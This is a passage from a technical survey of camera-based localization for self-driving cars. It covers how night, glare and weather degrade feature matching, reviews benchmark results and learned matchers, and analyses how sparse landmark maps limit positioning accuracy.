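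Headlights can cause several of these faults at once. In the night drives by Milford and colleagues, the car's own headlights overexposed the road and left the upper two thirds of the image dark. The lit part of the image contributed nothing to localization. An approaching car's headlights also saturated a series of images, and a stretch of road without any matches began there. *Driver2Map* (2026) reports that glare, reflections and dark areas hide lane markings and road edges, which may be all that a sparse map contains. Headlights also light a signpost from a different direction than the sun did during mapping, so its descriptor may no longer match the one in the map.

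A detector can accurately measure the sharp corners of a shadow, but those corners have no fixed place in the world. The tip of a 10-metre shadow moves by a couple of metres in an hour, and a truck's shadow moves with the truck. Any match to a shadow corner stored in the map is wrong, and so is any match between a shadow and a real landmark. RANSAC usually discards such matches if there are enough correct ones.

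Reflections on wet roads also cause false matches between features and landmarks. The reflection of a lamp 6 metres above the road appears 6 metres below the road surface, and the bright spot slides along the surface as the car moves. Matching the reflection to the real lamp introduces a height error of 12 metres, which is usually large enough for RANSAC to reject the match. Rabiee lists reflections, lens flare and the shadows of moving objects among the causes of catastrophic tracking failures.

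At a tunnel exit, the camera's exposure is still set for the dark, so the first images can be almost entirely white. If the camera needs half a second to adapt, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres without usable features, just after a stretch without a satellite signal. *Salient Sparse Visual Odometry With Pose-Only Supervision* (2024) describes an indoor test in a meeting room where the lights were repeatedly switched on and off. ORB-SLAM3 lost track. DROID-VO, a learned system, kept tracking, but its estimated path ended far from the start, although the camera had returned to roughly the same spot. Direct methods also have trouble with changes in brightness. *Online Photometric Calibration for Auto Exposure Video for Realtime Visual Odometry* (2017) found that the built-in brightness correction of one such program could not handle drastic exposure changes.

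### The first systematic benchmark

For a long time, nobody measured how much changing conditions reduce the accuracy of a camera pose. Researchers usually established the true pose of a test image by matching its features to the map, which works only if the image is easy to match. Toft, Sattler and colleagues avoided this circularity in two datasets with night images in *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018). A third dataset covered seasonal changes in vegetation.

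The Aachen Day-Night dataset has a map of 1.65 million points, reconstructed from 4,328 daytime photographs of the old city. Its test images are phone photographs, 824 taken by day and 98 by night. Automatic reconstruction failed for the night images, so the team marked 10 to 30 mapped points by hand in each one and computed the camera's pose from them. The resulting poses are uncertain by about 36 centimetres and 1 degree.

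RobotCar Seasons is closer to the problem a self-driving car faces. Its images come from a car that drove the same 10-kilometre route through Oxford for a year, with cameras facing left, right and backwards. One drive under an overcast sky supplied the map, and nine others supplied 11,934 test images. To find the true poses, the team aligned lidar scans from each drive with those from the mapping drive and corrected many of the alignments by hand. The median alignment error was below 10 centimetres and half a degree.

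The benchmark counts how many images a method places within each of three limits of the true pose: 0.25 metres and 2 degrees, 0.5 metres and 5 degrees, and 5 metres and 10 degrees. For the Aachen night images, the two tighter distances are 0.5 and 1 metre, because the true poses are less certain. The results below are for Active Search on the Oxford images. Active Search matches features to a 3D point map.

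| Condition | Within 0.25 m and 2° | Within 0.5 m and 5° | Within 5 m and 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, summer | 24.8% | 63.9% | 95.5% |
| Overcast, winter | 33.1% | 71.5% | 93.8% |
| Rain | 51.3% | 79.8% | 96.9% |
| Snow | 36.6% | 72.2% | 93.7% |
| Dawn | 36.2% | 68.9% | 89.4% |
| Dusk | 44.7% | 74.6% | 95.9% |
| Direct sun | 25.0% | 46.5% | 69.1% |
| Night | 0.5% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Night with rain | 1.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% |

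Weather made little difference by day, because most images show building façades, which look much the same in rain and snow. Direct sun reduced accuracy more, because it overexposed the images. Across all daytime conditions, Active Search placed 90.4% of images within 5 metres of their true position, but at night it placed only 4.3%. Rainy nights were slightly easier than dry ones, despite the wet roads. Toft and colleagues attribute this to the cameras' automatic exposure, which was longer on dry nights and caused more blur.

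Accuracy fell less at night for the phone photographs from Aachen. Active Search placed 43.9% of the night images within 5 metres of their true positions, compared with 96.6% of the day images. Phones process night photographs to bring out detail, and a pedestrian can hold the phone still.

In further tests, Active Search placed only 12.0% of night images within 5 metres, even when its search was limited to the correct 100-metre stretch of the Oxford route. Another method was given the map images taken near the true position, so it did not need to search, and it placed 44.1%. The difficulty of finding the right part of the map therefore explains some of the failures, but most night images failed even without it because their features no longer matched those in the map.

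Part of the problem is the detector, which has to find the same corners again at night. *Long-Term Visual Localization Revisited* (Toft, Maddern and colleagues, 2022) reports on a method that avoids this step by comparing descriptors across the whole night image. On dry nights in Oxford, it placed 96.9% of images within 5 metres but only 20.8% within 25 centimetres. The blurred images thus contained enough information to find the street, but rarely enough to place a car accurately in its lane.

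The 2018 figures are for single images without motion sensors. Methods have improved since, but night remains difficult. Two versions of *VVLoc* (2026) found the right place on the first attempt in 27% and 46% of cases on a day-to-night test. According to *BEVMAPMATCH* (2026), most localization research still ignores night driving.

### Gradual loss and silent failure

The benchmark gives an image with no pose the same score as an image with a wrong pose, although a missing pose is much safer for a car. As the light fades, the number of matches usually falls over many images, so the software can count them and withdraw the position before it becomes dangerous. In the meeting room, ORB-SLAM3 failed in this detectable way, whereas DROID-VO kept reporting positions as its error grew.

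Wrong matches do the most harm when they agree with one another. Toft and colleagues note that similar structures in different parts of a large map can make up to 99% of matches wrong. If those errors are random, they mostly cost time: by the RANSAC formula, a 99% chance of drawing one clean triple would take 4.6 million draws. But if the software matches each of a façade's identical windows to its neighbour, as with the row of lamp posts, every landmark is off by the same distance $d$ along the street. A camera position that is also off by $d$ fits these matches perfectly:

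$$R\,\big((X^{W}+d)-(c+d)\big)=R\,(X^{W}-c)$$

The landmarks have the same coordinates relative to the camera as before, so they project to the same pixels and the residuals contain only noise. The calculated uncertainty is also small because it depends on the number and spread of the matches, not on whether they are correct. With windows 3 metres apart, the car is 3 metres from its estimated position, an error nine times the limit for local streets.

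Changing light makes this more likely because it removes the details that distinguish one window from the next. Suppose that in daylight, 150 matches are correct, thanks to shop signs, doors and drainpipes, while 20 agree on a position shifted by one window. RANSAC chooses the correct position. After dark, the signs and doors disappear and only 12 correct matches remain, but the lit windows still produce the 20 wrong ones, so RANSAC chooses the wrong position. If the system requires at least 15 matches that agree, it accepts this pose, although it would have rejected the correct one.

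A motion filter can reject a sudden 3-metre jump only while its own prediction is good. After a long stretch without matches, that prediction can drift by more than 3 metres, and the wrong pose then looks plausible. Smaller biases, such as those from overexposed corners, may cause no jump, and comparing matches with one another does not reveal an error they all share. Requiring 30 agreeing matches would prevent the error at the façade, but it would also leave the car without a position on dark roads where it can get only 12 correct matches.

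## Methods for localizing across day, night and season

When a dark street yields only 12 correct matches, engineers can add map images that look more like the street at night, or they can make the matching less sensitive to changes in light. Most research focuses on the second approach, although the first is simpler.

### Mapping the same road several times

A survey car drives the road again at night, in rain and in snow, and the map stores each drive as a separate layer. The self-driving car then compares its image with the layer recorded in the most similar light, or with all of them, and chooses the pose supported by the most matches.

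Storage isn't the main obstacle. In *ImLoc*, Jiang and colleagues needed about 60 kilobytes for each map photograph and 17 for its depth map, and they could add images without rebuilding a 3D model. At these sizes, a layer with one image every two metres takes about 39 megabytes per kilometre for each camera.

Aligning the layers is harder. They have to share one coordinate system, and camera images can't reliably provide it because matching images across conditions is the step that fails. Lidar can align them, but in the RobotCar Seasons dataset its median alignment error was just under 10 centimetres, which would use up a third of the 0.29 metres allowed on local streets. There are also many conditions to cover, since a wet night differs from a dry one and lit windows change from one evening to the next. If the car searches every layer, it also encounters more structures that look alike.

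The usual benchmarks do not test maps with a night layer. The map of Aachen v1.1, the extended version of the Aachen dataset, consists of more than 6,000 daytime photographs, according to *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (2026). Night scores on this dataset therefore measure how well a method localizes night images using only a daytime map.

### Changing the image

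Some of the effect of light can be removed with arithmetic. An illumination-invariant image combines the red, green and blue values of each pixel, $R_R$, $R_G$ and $R_B$, into one number:

$$F=\log R_G-\alpha\log R_B-(1-\alpha)\log R_R$$

Doubling the light adds the same amount to all three logarithms, and the three weights sum to zero, so $F$ stays the same. Daylight also changes colour, from reddish at sunset to bluish in the shade. If daylight behaves like the glow of a hot body, this shifts each logarithm in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength that the channel measures. The shifts cancel if

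$$\frac{1}{\lambda_G}=\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_B}+\frac{1-\alpha}{\lambda_R}$$

For channels at 470, 540 and 620 nanometres, $\alpha$ is about 0.46. Shadows then largely disappear from the image, because shaded ground differs from sunlit ground only in the brightness and colour of the light it receives.

The method works better in sunlight than at night, because street lamps don't glow like hot bodies and the logarithm amplifies noise in dark pixels. An error of one unit changes the logarithm by 0.22 if the pixel's value is 4, but by only 0.005 if it is 200. The transform also removes edges where only the brightness differs, such as those between white paint and grey asphalt, so lane lines fade along with the shadows.

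A neural network can instead translate the night image into a daytime one before matching. *Night-to-Day Image Translation for Retrieval-based Localization* (2018) did this with images from the Oxford car. The map stays as it is, and training needs only unlabelled images, but the network learns the look of one daytime dataset and needs retraining for another. The network can also invent detail, which is a risk for a car. Where the night image is black, it can only fill in what daytime streets usually look like, so the car may localize from façade corners that the camera did not record.

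Relighting the training images avoids this problem, because the car then works with its real camera image. *Dark Side Augmentation* (2023) trains an image generator on 86,385 day and 10,039 night photographs, then uses it to make night examples for networks that search a map for similar images. *Controllable Data Augmentation Through Deep Relighting* (2021) relit the training images of two learned features, R2D2 and SuperPoint, and tested them on the night images of Aachen v1.1. The share of these images localized within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees rose from 60.2% to 63.9% for R2D2 and from 58.6% to 62.3% for SuperPoint. Each gain is seven of the 191 night images. With a training set of only 300 scenes, R2D2 improved much more, from 40.8% to 53.9%, so relighting seems to help most when training data is scarce.

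### Learned features and matchers

Hand-designed descriptors record the pattern of light and dark around a corner, and that pattern changes when a street lamp replaces the sun. Learned features come from a neural network trained on pairs of photographs. Training makes descriptors of the same point more similar and those of different points less similar, so the network comes to rely on whatever stays the same between the two photographs.

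Learned matchers replace the step that pairs the features. The older rule accepts a pair if each feature is the other's nearest neighbour in descriptor space. As Du, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Feature Matching*, explain, this rule compares descriptors without any exchange of information between the two images. SuperGlue, a network from 2020, takes all the features of both images into account before it pairs any of them. Its faster successor, LightGlue, computes a similarity score $S_{ij}$ for feature $i$ in one image and feature $j$ in the other, and turns it into a match probability:

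$$P_{ij}=\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\;\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{kj}}}\;\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}}$$

The factors $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, between 0 and 1, estimate how likely each feature is to have a partner in the other image. Suppose each image shows five identical windows with nothing around them to tell them apart. Both fractions are then one fifth, and the probability is at most 0.04, low enough to drop the match. But the fractions compare only the features the detector found. If darkness hides the true partner and leaves one look-alike, both fractions can be close to 1, and only the $\sigma$ factors can prevent a wrong match.

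*R-SCoRe* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for the original Aachen dataset, which has 98 night images. Active Search, which uses hand-crafted features, localized 39.8% of the night images to within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees. HLoc, a pipeline that grew out of the coarse-to-fine method of Sarlin and colleagues, localized 86.7% using SuperPoint and SuperGlue. By day, Active Search reached 85.3% and HLoc 89.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features, because HLoc also searches the map differently.

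Scores from different versions of a dataset aren't comparable. *Reference Pose Generation for Long-term Visual Localization* (2020) corrected the reference poses of the Aachen night images and added new ones. On the extended version, HLoc with the same features and matcher reaches only 73.3% at night according to *ImLoc*, presumably because the added images are harder. The main test sets are as follows.

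| Dataset | Map images | Night test images | Recorded with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen Day-Night, original | 4,328 | 98 | Phone |
| Aachen Day-Night v1.1 | 6,697 | 191 | Phone, at least for the original 98 |
| RobotCar Seasons | 20,862 | 1,314 dry, 1,320 in rain | Car |
| Oxford Day-and-Night | 5,466 | 7,179 | Wearer's-eye view |

On Aachen v1.1, *ImLoc* scores 89.3% by day and 74.3% at night. At night, it localizes two more images than HLoc does with features from 2018 and a matcher from 2020. The improvement is larger at the looser limit of 50 centimetres and 5 degrees, where *ImLoc* localizes 91.6% of night images and HLoc 87.4%.

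### What night training costs by day

Training a feature usually requires knowing which pixels in two photographs show the same point. Developers mostly get these matches from 3D reconstructions built with hand-crafted features. Those features rarely match night photographs to day ones, so night examples are scarce.

*RIPE* (Künzel, Hilsmann and Eisert, 2025) trains a network using only pairs of photographs labeled by whether they show the same scene. The network proposes features, the software matches them, and RANSAC keeps the matches that fit a single camera movement. If the pair shows the same scene, the network receives a reward for each match that RANSAC keeps. Because training needs only these labels, it was easy to add photographs from Tokyo 24/7, a dataset of 125 places by day, at dusk and at night.

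Replacing 20% of the training data with the Tokyo photographs raised the night score on Aachen v1.1 from 52.9% to 60.2% and left the day score at 81.6%. When 60% was replaced, the night score fell back to 54.5% and the day score dropped to 71.8%. Künzel and colleagues suspect that the photographs vary too little in viewpoint, so the network learned to handle darkness but became worse at handling changes in angle.

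The successor, *RIPE++* (Künzel, Eisert and Hilsmann, 2026), also penalizes matches that RANSAC discards, and needs no pairs from different scenes. Even a 20% share of Tokyo photographs in the training data lowered the day score by 2.5 points (about 21 images), while raising the night score by 5.7 points (11 images). Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on when the car drives, unless it carries separate networks for day and night.

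The same experiment compared several current image features on Aachen v1.1, using nearest-neighbour matching for all of them. Each score is the share of query images localized to within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees of the true pose.

| Features | Day | Night | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaCo | 87.4% | 72.8% | 14.6 |
| DaD | 88.9% | 69.6% | 19.3 |
| ALIKED | 85.5% | 66.0% | 19.5 |
| DISK | 81.9% | 61.8% | 20.1 |
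| RIPE++ with Tokyo photographs | 78.8% | 60.2% | 18.6 |
| DeDoDe | 81.8% | 55.5% | 26.3 |
| RIPE++ | 81.3% | 54.5% | 26.8 |
| RIPE | 80.9% | 45.0% | 35.9 |

Every feature does worse at night, and the day score doesn't reliably predict the night score. DISK and DeDoDe are level by day but six points apart at night. Small differences in such tables mean little, because the same feature can score quite differently on the same dataset in another paper. In the 2025 paper, ALIKED scored 73.3% at night and RIPE 52.9%, both more than seven points higher than in 2026, while DeDoDe scored eight points lower. Different software versions and image sizes presumably explain these discrepancies. ALIKED also had an advantage because its training data included photographs from Aachen.

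Rewarding matches that survive RANSAC has a safety weakness, because matches that are all off by one window also survive and are rewarded. Künzel and colleagues checked 1,500 pairs of unrelated scenes and found 8.4% fewer false matches with RIPE++ than with RIPE. This suggests that RIPE++ is less likely to confuse one landmark building with another, but the check didn't test confusion between neighbouring windows.

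### Results from Oxford and from driving data

Oxford Day-and-Night, a recent dataset with five sites, shows how much night performance depends on the place. In *ImLoc*, Jiang and colleagues tested several methods on it and reported the share of images each localized to within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees.

| Method | Day, average | Night, average | Night, Keble College |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLoc with SuperPoint and LightGlue | 95.4% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
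| HLoc with ALIKED and LightGlue | 95.4% | 57.6% | 24.6% |
| HLoc with RoMa | 93.8% | 70.6% | 35.5% |
| *ImLoc* with RoMa | 97.9% | 74.8% | 37.4% |

RoMa is a dense matcher. It looks for a match for every pixel, so it doesn't depend on a detector finding the same corners at night. That helps at every site, but at Keble College *ImLoc* still failed to locate 46% of night images to within one metre and 10 degrees. It located all the daytime images there to within those limits. Averaging the results over five sites would hide this gap from anyone planning a route past the college.

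Dense matching is also slow. Each pair of images takes about 80 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, and the Oxford tests compared every image with 50 map images. This takes about four seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 50 metres. If the car's position is already roughly known, one or two map images could be enough. Small networks are also far quicker. *LiftFeat* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) takes 7.4 milliseconds on an embedded computer. It adds an estimate of each surface's orientation, which doesn't change with the light. However, this estimate comes from the same camera image, so darkness can degrade it as well.

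The RIPE experiments tested localization across seasons and weather on Boreas, a dataset from a car that drove one route throughout a year. The map came from a drive in May. Heavy snowfall in January was the hardest test. ALIKED placed 72.4% of images within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees, compared with 37.6% for SIFT, a hand-crafted feature. In rain, ALIKED reached 95.1% and SIFT 87.1%. One drive is labelled "dark", but its file name gives a start time of 13:58 in November, so it was probably recorded on a gloomy day, and ALIKED's 89.6% on it is weak evidence of how well the method works at night.

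The car maker NIO and its partners report that *VVLoc*, which combines several cameras in one network, is in mass production. In their day-to-night test in a parking area, for which it was not retrained, even the better version had the right place among its top five candidates in only 60% of cases.

### Lane lines, poles and lidar maps

A lane line stays a lane line at night, even if its pixels look different. Semantic localization uses this by having a network label lane lines, poles and signs in the image and then matching them to mapped objects of the same type. The pose has to bring each mapped line onto the detected one. For a point $P$ on the mapped line, the error is

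$$r=l^{\top}\,\pi(P)$$

where $\pi(P)$ is the point's position in the image, written with a 1 as its third coordinate, and $l$ holds the three coefficients of the detected line. Sliding the car along a straight lane line leaves $r$ at zero, so the line fixes its sideways position and heading but not its distance along the road. Poles and signs have to supply that. Objects of one type also look alike by design, which makes it easy to match a pole to its neighbour, and the labelling network can itself fail in glare or snow.

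A lidar map does not depend on lighting. Lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, so surveys at noon and midnight give the same geometry. But a photograph is hard to compare with a cloud of points. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From LiDAR Maps to Visual Localization*, therefore render the map as an artificial image seen from the predicted pose, with contrast from the surfaces' laser reflectivity and edges from changes in depth. An ordinary learned matcher then matches this image to the camera's. Each pixel of the artificial image is linked to its 3D point, so the pose can be computed directly from the matches.

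The system was tested on an indoor robot with a stereo camera and inertial sensors. On two runs with strong changes in light, its root-mean-square position error was 29.6 and 16.0 centimetres, compared with 38.7 and 29.9 centimetres for the best method without a map. Two methods that matched only lines or relied heavily on them had errors of one to nearly three metres. The system processed about 13 images a second on a laptop.

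This is promising for a car, but 29.6 centimetres is the typical error, whereas the 29-centimetre requirement for local streets is a limit that the car may almost never exceed. The lidar map also solves only part of the problem, because the camera image still depends on light. The geometry changes too, as trees lose their leaves and snow piles up at the kerb. Zhao and colleagues add that the method depends mainly on point matches where the map holds few clear lines and planes. On a standard drone dataset, the method found the position to within 30 centimetres in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 95.3% for HLoc with a map of photographs.

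### Networks that output 3D points

Feed-forward 3D models such as DUSt3R and MASt3R take two or more photographs and output a 3D position for each pixel in a single pass. They can use the overall shape of a scene when individual corners are no longer visible, which makes them attractive for night. There is still little evidence that they can localize across changing light. In the RIPE comparison on difficult pairs of tourist photographs, MASt3R scored 22.8 out of 100 for recovering the relative camera pose to within 5 degrees, while RoMa scored 68.3 and SIFT 37.3, though the test's large images may not have suited MASt3R. Du and colleagues still list the weak integration of 3D models with matching as an open problem. If a network outputs the pose directly, engineers also can't check the residuals of individual landmarks.

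*R-SCoRe* trains a network on one site, so that the network serves as the map and gives the 3D position of each pixel it recognizes. It placed 64.3% of night images within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees on the original Aachen dataset but 2.7% on Oxford Day-and-Night, a drop that testing only on Aachen would not have revealed.

### Why a benchmark score is not safety evidence

The standard test counts a pose as correct if it is within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees of the true pose. The distance threshold is close to the 29 centimetres that Reid and colleagues allow on local streets, but they allow a heading error of only 0.5 degrees on those streets and 1.5 degrees on freeways. A pose can therefore pass the test even if its heading error exceeds their limit.

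The test sets also contain far too few images to show that a method is safe enough for a driverless car, which may have at most one dangerous localization failure in a hundred million hours. If a method placed all 7,179 Oxford night images correctly, this would show with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about one image in 2,400. Even that assumes the images are independent, which neighbouring frames are not. The best method fails to place a quarter of the night images correctly. A car using it could still be safe, because motion sensors and consistency checks could catch many of the errors, but the score doesn't measure how many.

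The cameras in these datasets were also not used as they would be on a car. Sattler and colleagues, who built the original Aachen Day-Night dataset, took its night images with a phone that combined several exposures to keep detail in both dark and bright areas. A pedestrian wearing the camera recorded the Oxford Day-and-Night images. Neither dataset reproduces the blur from driving at 50 km/h or the glare of oncoming headlights through a windscreen. The scores therefore describe a different task from localizing a car, but they may not be too optimistic in every respect, because a worn camera adds difficulties such as abrupt head turns.

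A more useful test for a car would report the errors in the poses the software accepted, separately for each road and lighting condition, and list the largest errors individually. At Keble College, it would show whether the 46% were missing poses or wrong ones.

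## What happens when the map holds few landmarks

The map of Aachen holds 1.65 million points, so a night image can lose most of its matches and still have enough to compute a pose. Maps for production cars are far smaller. Many hold little more than lane lines, signs and poles, and a car may have only three or four of these in view. If it misses or mismatches one, its position estimate becomes noticeably less accurate.

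A map can have too few usable landmarks for three reasons. Some roads have little to map, such as a stretch of motorway between two signs. Some maps hold plenty of landmarks, but the survey car recorded them on one bright afternoon, and few of them match camera images taken after dark. Others are out of date because a road crew has since moved signs or repainted lanes. Engineers can find a shortage of landmarks by counting them on the map, but they have to drive the road again to find poor night coverage or outdated objects.

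### From point clouds to street maps

Point clouds built from photographs take up the most space, because they store a descriptor with every point. *OrienterNet* (Sarlin, DeTone and colleagues, 2023) puts them at 42 GB per square kilometre. *Exploiting Sparse Semantic HD Maps for Self-Driving Vehicle Localization* (Ma, Tartavull and colleagues, 2019) reports about 1.5 GB for a lidar point cloud and less than 0.6 MB for its own map, which keeps only lane boundaries and traffic signs.

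*RoadMap* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) maps only the markings painted on the road. Survey cars with accurate satellite receivers label lane lines, stop lines, crossings and arrows in their camera images and project the labels onto the ground plane. The map divides the ground into 10-centimetre cells, and each observation adds one vote for a label in its cell. A server adds up the votes from many cars and stores the outlines of the resulting shapes. An ordinary car labels its own images in the same way, then shifts and turns the result until it fits the map.

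Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance cameras, collects its map from customers' cars. The cars upload about 10 KB per kilometre describing lane markings, kerbs, signs and poles. According to Mobileye's *REM™ Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021), its map of Japan covers 25,000 kilometres of road in 400 MB. Mobileye's *HD Maps vs AV Maps* (2021) promises localization to 10 centimetres but describes no test.

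The table converts sizes per area into sizes per kilometre of road by assuming 10 kilometres of road per square kilometre, a round figure for a city.

| Map | Published size | Per km of road | Reported position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D points from photographs | 42 GB per km² | about 4 GB | Centimetres in good conditions |
| Lidar point cloud | 1.5 GB per km² | about 150 MB | About 0.1 m on average |
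| Satellite image | 75 MB per km² | about 7.5 MB | 2.84 m on average in a 2026 road test |
| OpenStreetMap, a free street map | 4.8 MB per km² | about 0.5 MB | From under 1 m to several metres |
| Lane boundaries and signs | 0.6 MB per km² | about 60 KB | Median 0.05 m sideways, 1.12 m forwards |
| Road markings | 36 KB per km | 36 KB | 0.04 m on average in each direction |
| Mobileye's map | 400 MB for 25,000 km | 16 KB | 0.10 m, according to the company |

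Map size is a poor guide to accuracy. The street map takes up more space than the lane map because it covers every building and tree, but it places them less precisely. The lane map's storage figure per square kilometre is probably too low, because Ma and colleagues worked on highways, where a square kilometre contains less road.

The errors come from different tests, some of them easy. Qin and colleagues report smaller errors for their camera than for a lidar system in the same part of Shanghai. They took the true position from a satellite receiver that they say reaches centimetre accuracy only in the open, so the result is little evidence of accuracy on streets between tall buildings. Their projection also assumes a flat road. If braking tips the car's nose down by half a degree, a system with its camera 1.5 metres above the ground misplaces a stop line 10 metres ahead by about 0.6 metres,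 unless motion sensors correct for the tilt.

### What lane lines and poles can fix

A car cannot determine how far along the road it is from straight lane lines alone. Consistent with this, the single-camera system in *Monocular Localization with Semantics Map for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which used a map of lane markings and poles, had larger errors forwards than sideways. Its root-mean-square error was 0.49 metres. It did worse in an industrial park where lane markings were scarce and incomplete.

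*Road Mapping and Localization using Sparse Semantic Visual Features* (2021) uses signs, lamps and the corners of dashed lines to determine the car's position along the road. The dashes are common, but they repeat at regular intervals, so a position off by one interval matches them as well as the true position does.

A pole does not have this problem if it stands alone. As *Pole-based Vehicle Localization with Vector Maps* (2024) points out, a single camera measures only the pole's direction and not its distance. If the car already knows its sideways position and heading from the lane lines, the direction is enough. For a pole at a distance $a$ to the side, seen at an angle $\beta$ from straight ahead, the forward distance $d$ and its error $\delta d$ are

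$$d=\frac{a}{\tan\beta},\qquad \delta d\approx\frac{d^2+a^2}{a}\,\delta\beta+\frac{d}{a}\,\delta a$$

where $\delta\beta$ is the error in the angle, in radians, and $\delta a$ is the error in the sideways distance. Suppose the pole stands 4 metres to the side and the camera measures its direction to 0.1 degrees, or about 1.7 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. From 30 metres away, this fixes the forward position to 0.40 metres. From 10 metres, it fixes it to 0.05 metres.

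The lane lines have to be accurate for this to work. A heading error adds directly to $\delta\beta$, because the camera measures the angle relative to the car. An error of 0.5 degrees, the most that Reid and colleagues allow on local streets, shifts the forward position by 2 metres when the pole is 30 metres away and by 0.25 metres when it is 10 metres away. A sideways error of 5 centimetres adds 0.38 metres at the longer distance and 0.13 metres at the shorter one. Worn lane lines can therefore make the forward position inaccurate even when the pole is clearly visible.

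Once the pole has left the image, the car depends on dead reckoning. If its position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, the error reaches the 0.29 metres allowed on local streets after 29 metres, or about two seconds at 50 km/h. On a freeway, the error reaches the 1.40 metres allowed lengthwise after 140 metres. These distances are optimistic because they assume that the position fix from the last pole had no error and that the drift never exceeds 1%.

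On the highways that Ma and colleagues drove, signs were sometimes a kilometre apart, and the car's motion sensors could drift by 7 metres between them. Their tests covered 312 kilometres and used both lidar and a camera to detect lanes and locate signs. All four combinations below also include the motion sensors.

| Inputs | Forward error, median | Forward error, 99% | Sideways error, median | Sideways error, 99% |
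|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes | 13.45 m | 51.59 m | 0.20 m | 1.59 m |
| Lanes and signs | 6.23 m | 51.70 m | 0.10 m | 1.41 m |
| Lanes and GPS | 1.53 m | 6.27 m | 0.06 m | 0.43 m |
| Lanes, signs and GPS | 1.12 m | 5.92 m | 0.05 m | 0.23 m |

Adding signs to the lanes halved the median forward error but left the 99% figure unchanged, presumably because the worst errors built up where there were no signs. GPS prevented those errors, although it is only accurate to a few metres. With all inputs, the forward error stayed below 3.55 metres 95% of the time, so it exceeded the 1.40-metre limit in at least one position in twenty.

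The sideways result looks much better, at 0.23 metres against a limit of 0.57, but it depends on the software starting with the car in the correct lane. The software searched only 0.75 metres to either side of the position it predicted from the previous one. If its starting estimate had been one lane off, the lane lines would have fitted just as well, and the correct lane would have been outside the search range.

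*Autonomous Urban Localization and Navigation with Limited Information* (2018) reports road tests with a far sparser map, which had about one landmark for every two square kilometres. The car detected 60% of the landmarks and drove nearly 10 kilometres between landmarks without getting lost. That is useful for navigating a city, but a car's position estimate can be off by several metres even when it identifies the correct street.

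### How darkness thins out a map

A landmark only helps if the camera can detect it. Suppose darkness hides each mapped object independently with probability one half. With 200 mapped points in view, the camera still detects about 100, which is plenty. With four poles in view, the chance that it detects fewer than two is 5 in 16, or 31%. The real chance could be higher, because a broken street lamp or a dirty windscreen can hide several poles at once.

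Darkness also shortens the distance at which the camera detects a landmark. For example, a road might have a pole every 50 metres, and a front camera might lose sight of each pole when it is 10 metres ahead. If the camera detects poles from 100 metres by day, at least one is always in view. If it detects them only from 30 metres at night, the car travels 30 metres out of every 50 without a landmark. At 1% drift, that adds 0.30 metres of error, slightly more than the local-street limit, so the map no longer supports driving on that street at night.

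Traffic signs reflect headlights, and Ma and colleagues show a night image in which their software labelled the signs correctly. A map of signs may therefore lose fewer of its usable landmarks after dark than a map of unlit poles or building corners.

The effect is regular enough to predict. Bürki, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2016), in *Appearance-Based Landmark Selection for Efficient Long-Term Visual Localization*, combined many drives in one map and estimated which landmarks a car was likely to see next from those it had just seen. Their score for a landmark $l$ is

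$$f(l)=\frac{1}{|Z'|}\sum_{z\in Z'}|V_z|$$

where $Z'$ is the set of past drives on which a car saw $l$, and $|V_z|$ is the number of recently seen landmarks that also appeared on drive $z$. Suppose the car has just seen ten landmarks, of which an earlier night drive recorded nine and a day drive two. A lit shop sign that only the night drive recorded scores 9, and a tree that only the day drive recorded scores 2. The server sends the car the landmarks with the highest scores.

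Bürki and colleagues tested this on 31 drives through a car park over one year and 26 drives through a small city, from daytime into night. The car needed far fewer landmarks and localized about as well as or better than with the full map. But the score can only be used to choose among landmarks that an earlier drive recorded. If every survey took place by day, there may be few suitable landmarks to send at night.

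### Thinning a map on purpose

Engineers also remove landmarks deliberately, to save storage and computing time. The usual aim is to keep as few as possible while leaving at least $K$ visible in every image that went into the map. Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Efficient Map Sparsification Based on 2D and 3D Discretized Grids*, write this as

$$\min_{x,\,\xi}\;\; q^{\top}x+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\xi\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad Ax\ge K\mathbf{1}-\xi$$

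Each entry of $x$ is 1 if the map keeps a landmark and 0 if it drops it. The weights $q$ favor keeping landmarks that many images matched. Each row of $A$ marks the landmarks visible in one image, so $Ax$ gives the number kept in each image. The vector $\xi$ gives each image's shortfall from $K$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for it. Without $\xi$, a single image with too few landmarks would make the problem unsolvable.

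Selecting landmarks by count alone can leave all the remaining ones in one corner of the image, where they give a poor estimate of the car's pose. Zhang and Liu therefore divide each image into a grid and add a penalty for every empty cell. They reduced a map of one drive in the KITTI dataset from 141,000 landmarks to about 5,000, and the software still localized 96% of the images.

That result shows how much of a map is redundant under ideal conditions. The test images came from the same drive as the map, with identical light and camera positions. An image also counted as localized if enough matches agreed, whether or not the pose was accurate. Zhang and Liu warn that thinned maps can fail unexpectedly when a car sees the scene from another angle. To prevent this, they estimate the region from which each landmark is visible and require a minimum number of landmarks throughout the surrounding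 space.

The same problem arises when the light changes. If thinning leaves 30 landmarks per daytime image and 6% of them still match at night, the car has about two. With the full map, it might have had 200 per daytime image and 12 at night. One remedy would be to add night images as further rows of $A$, so that thinning has to leave enough landmarks for them too.

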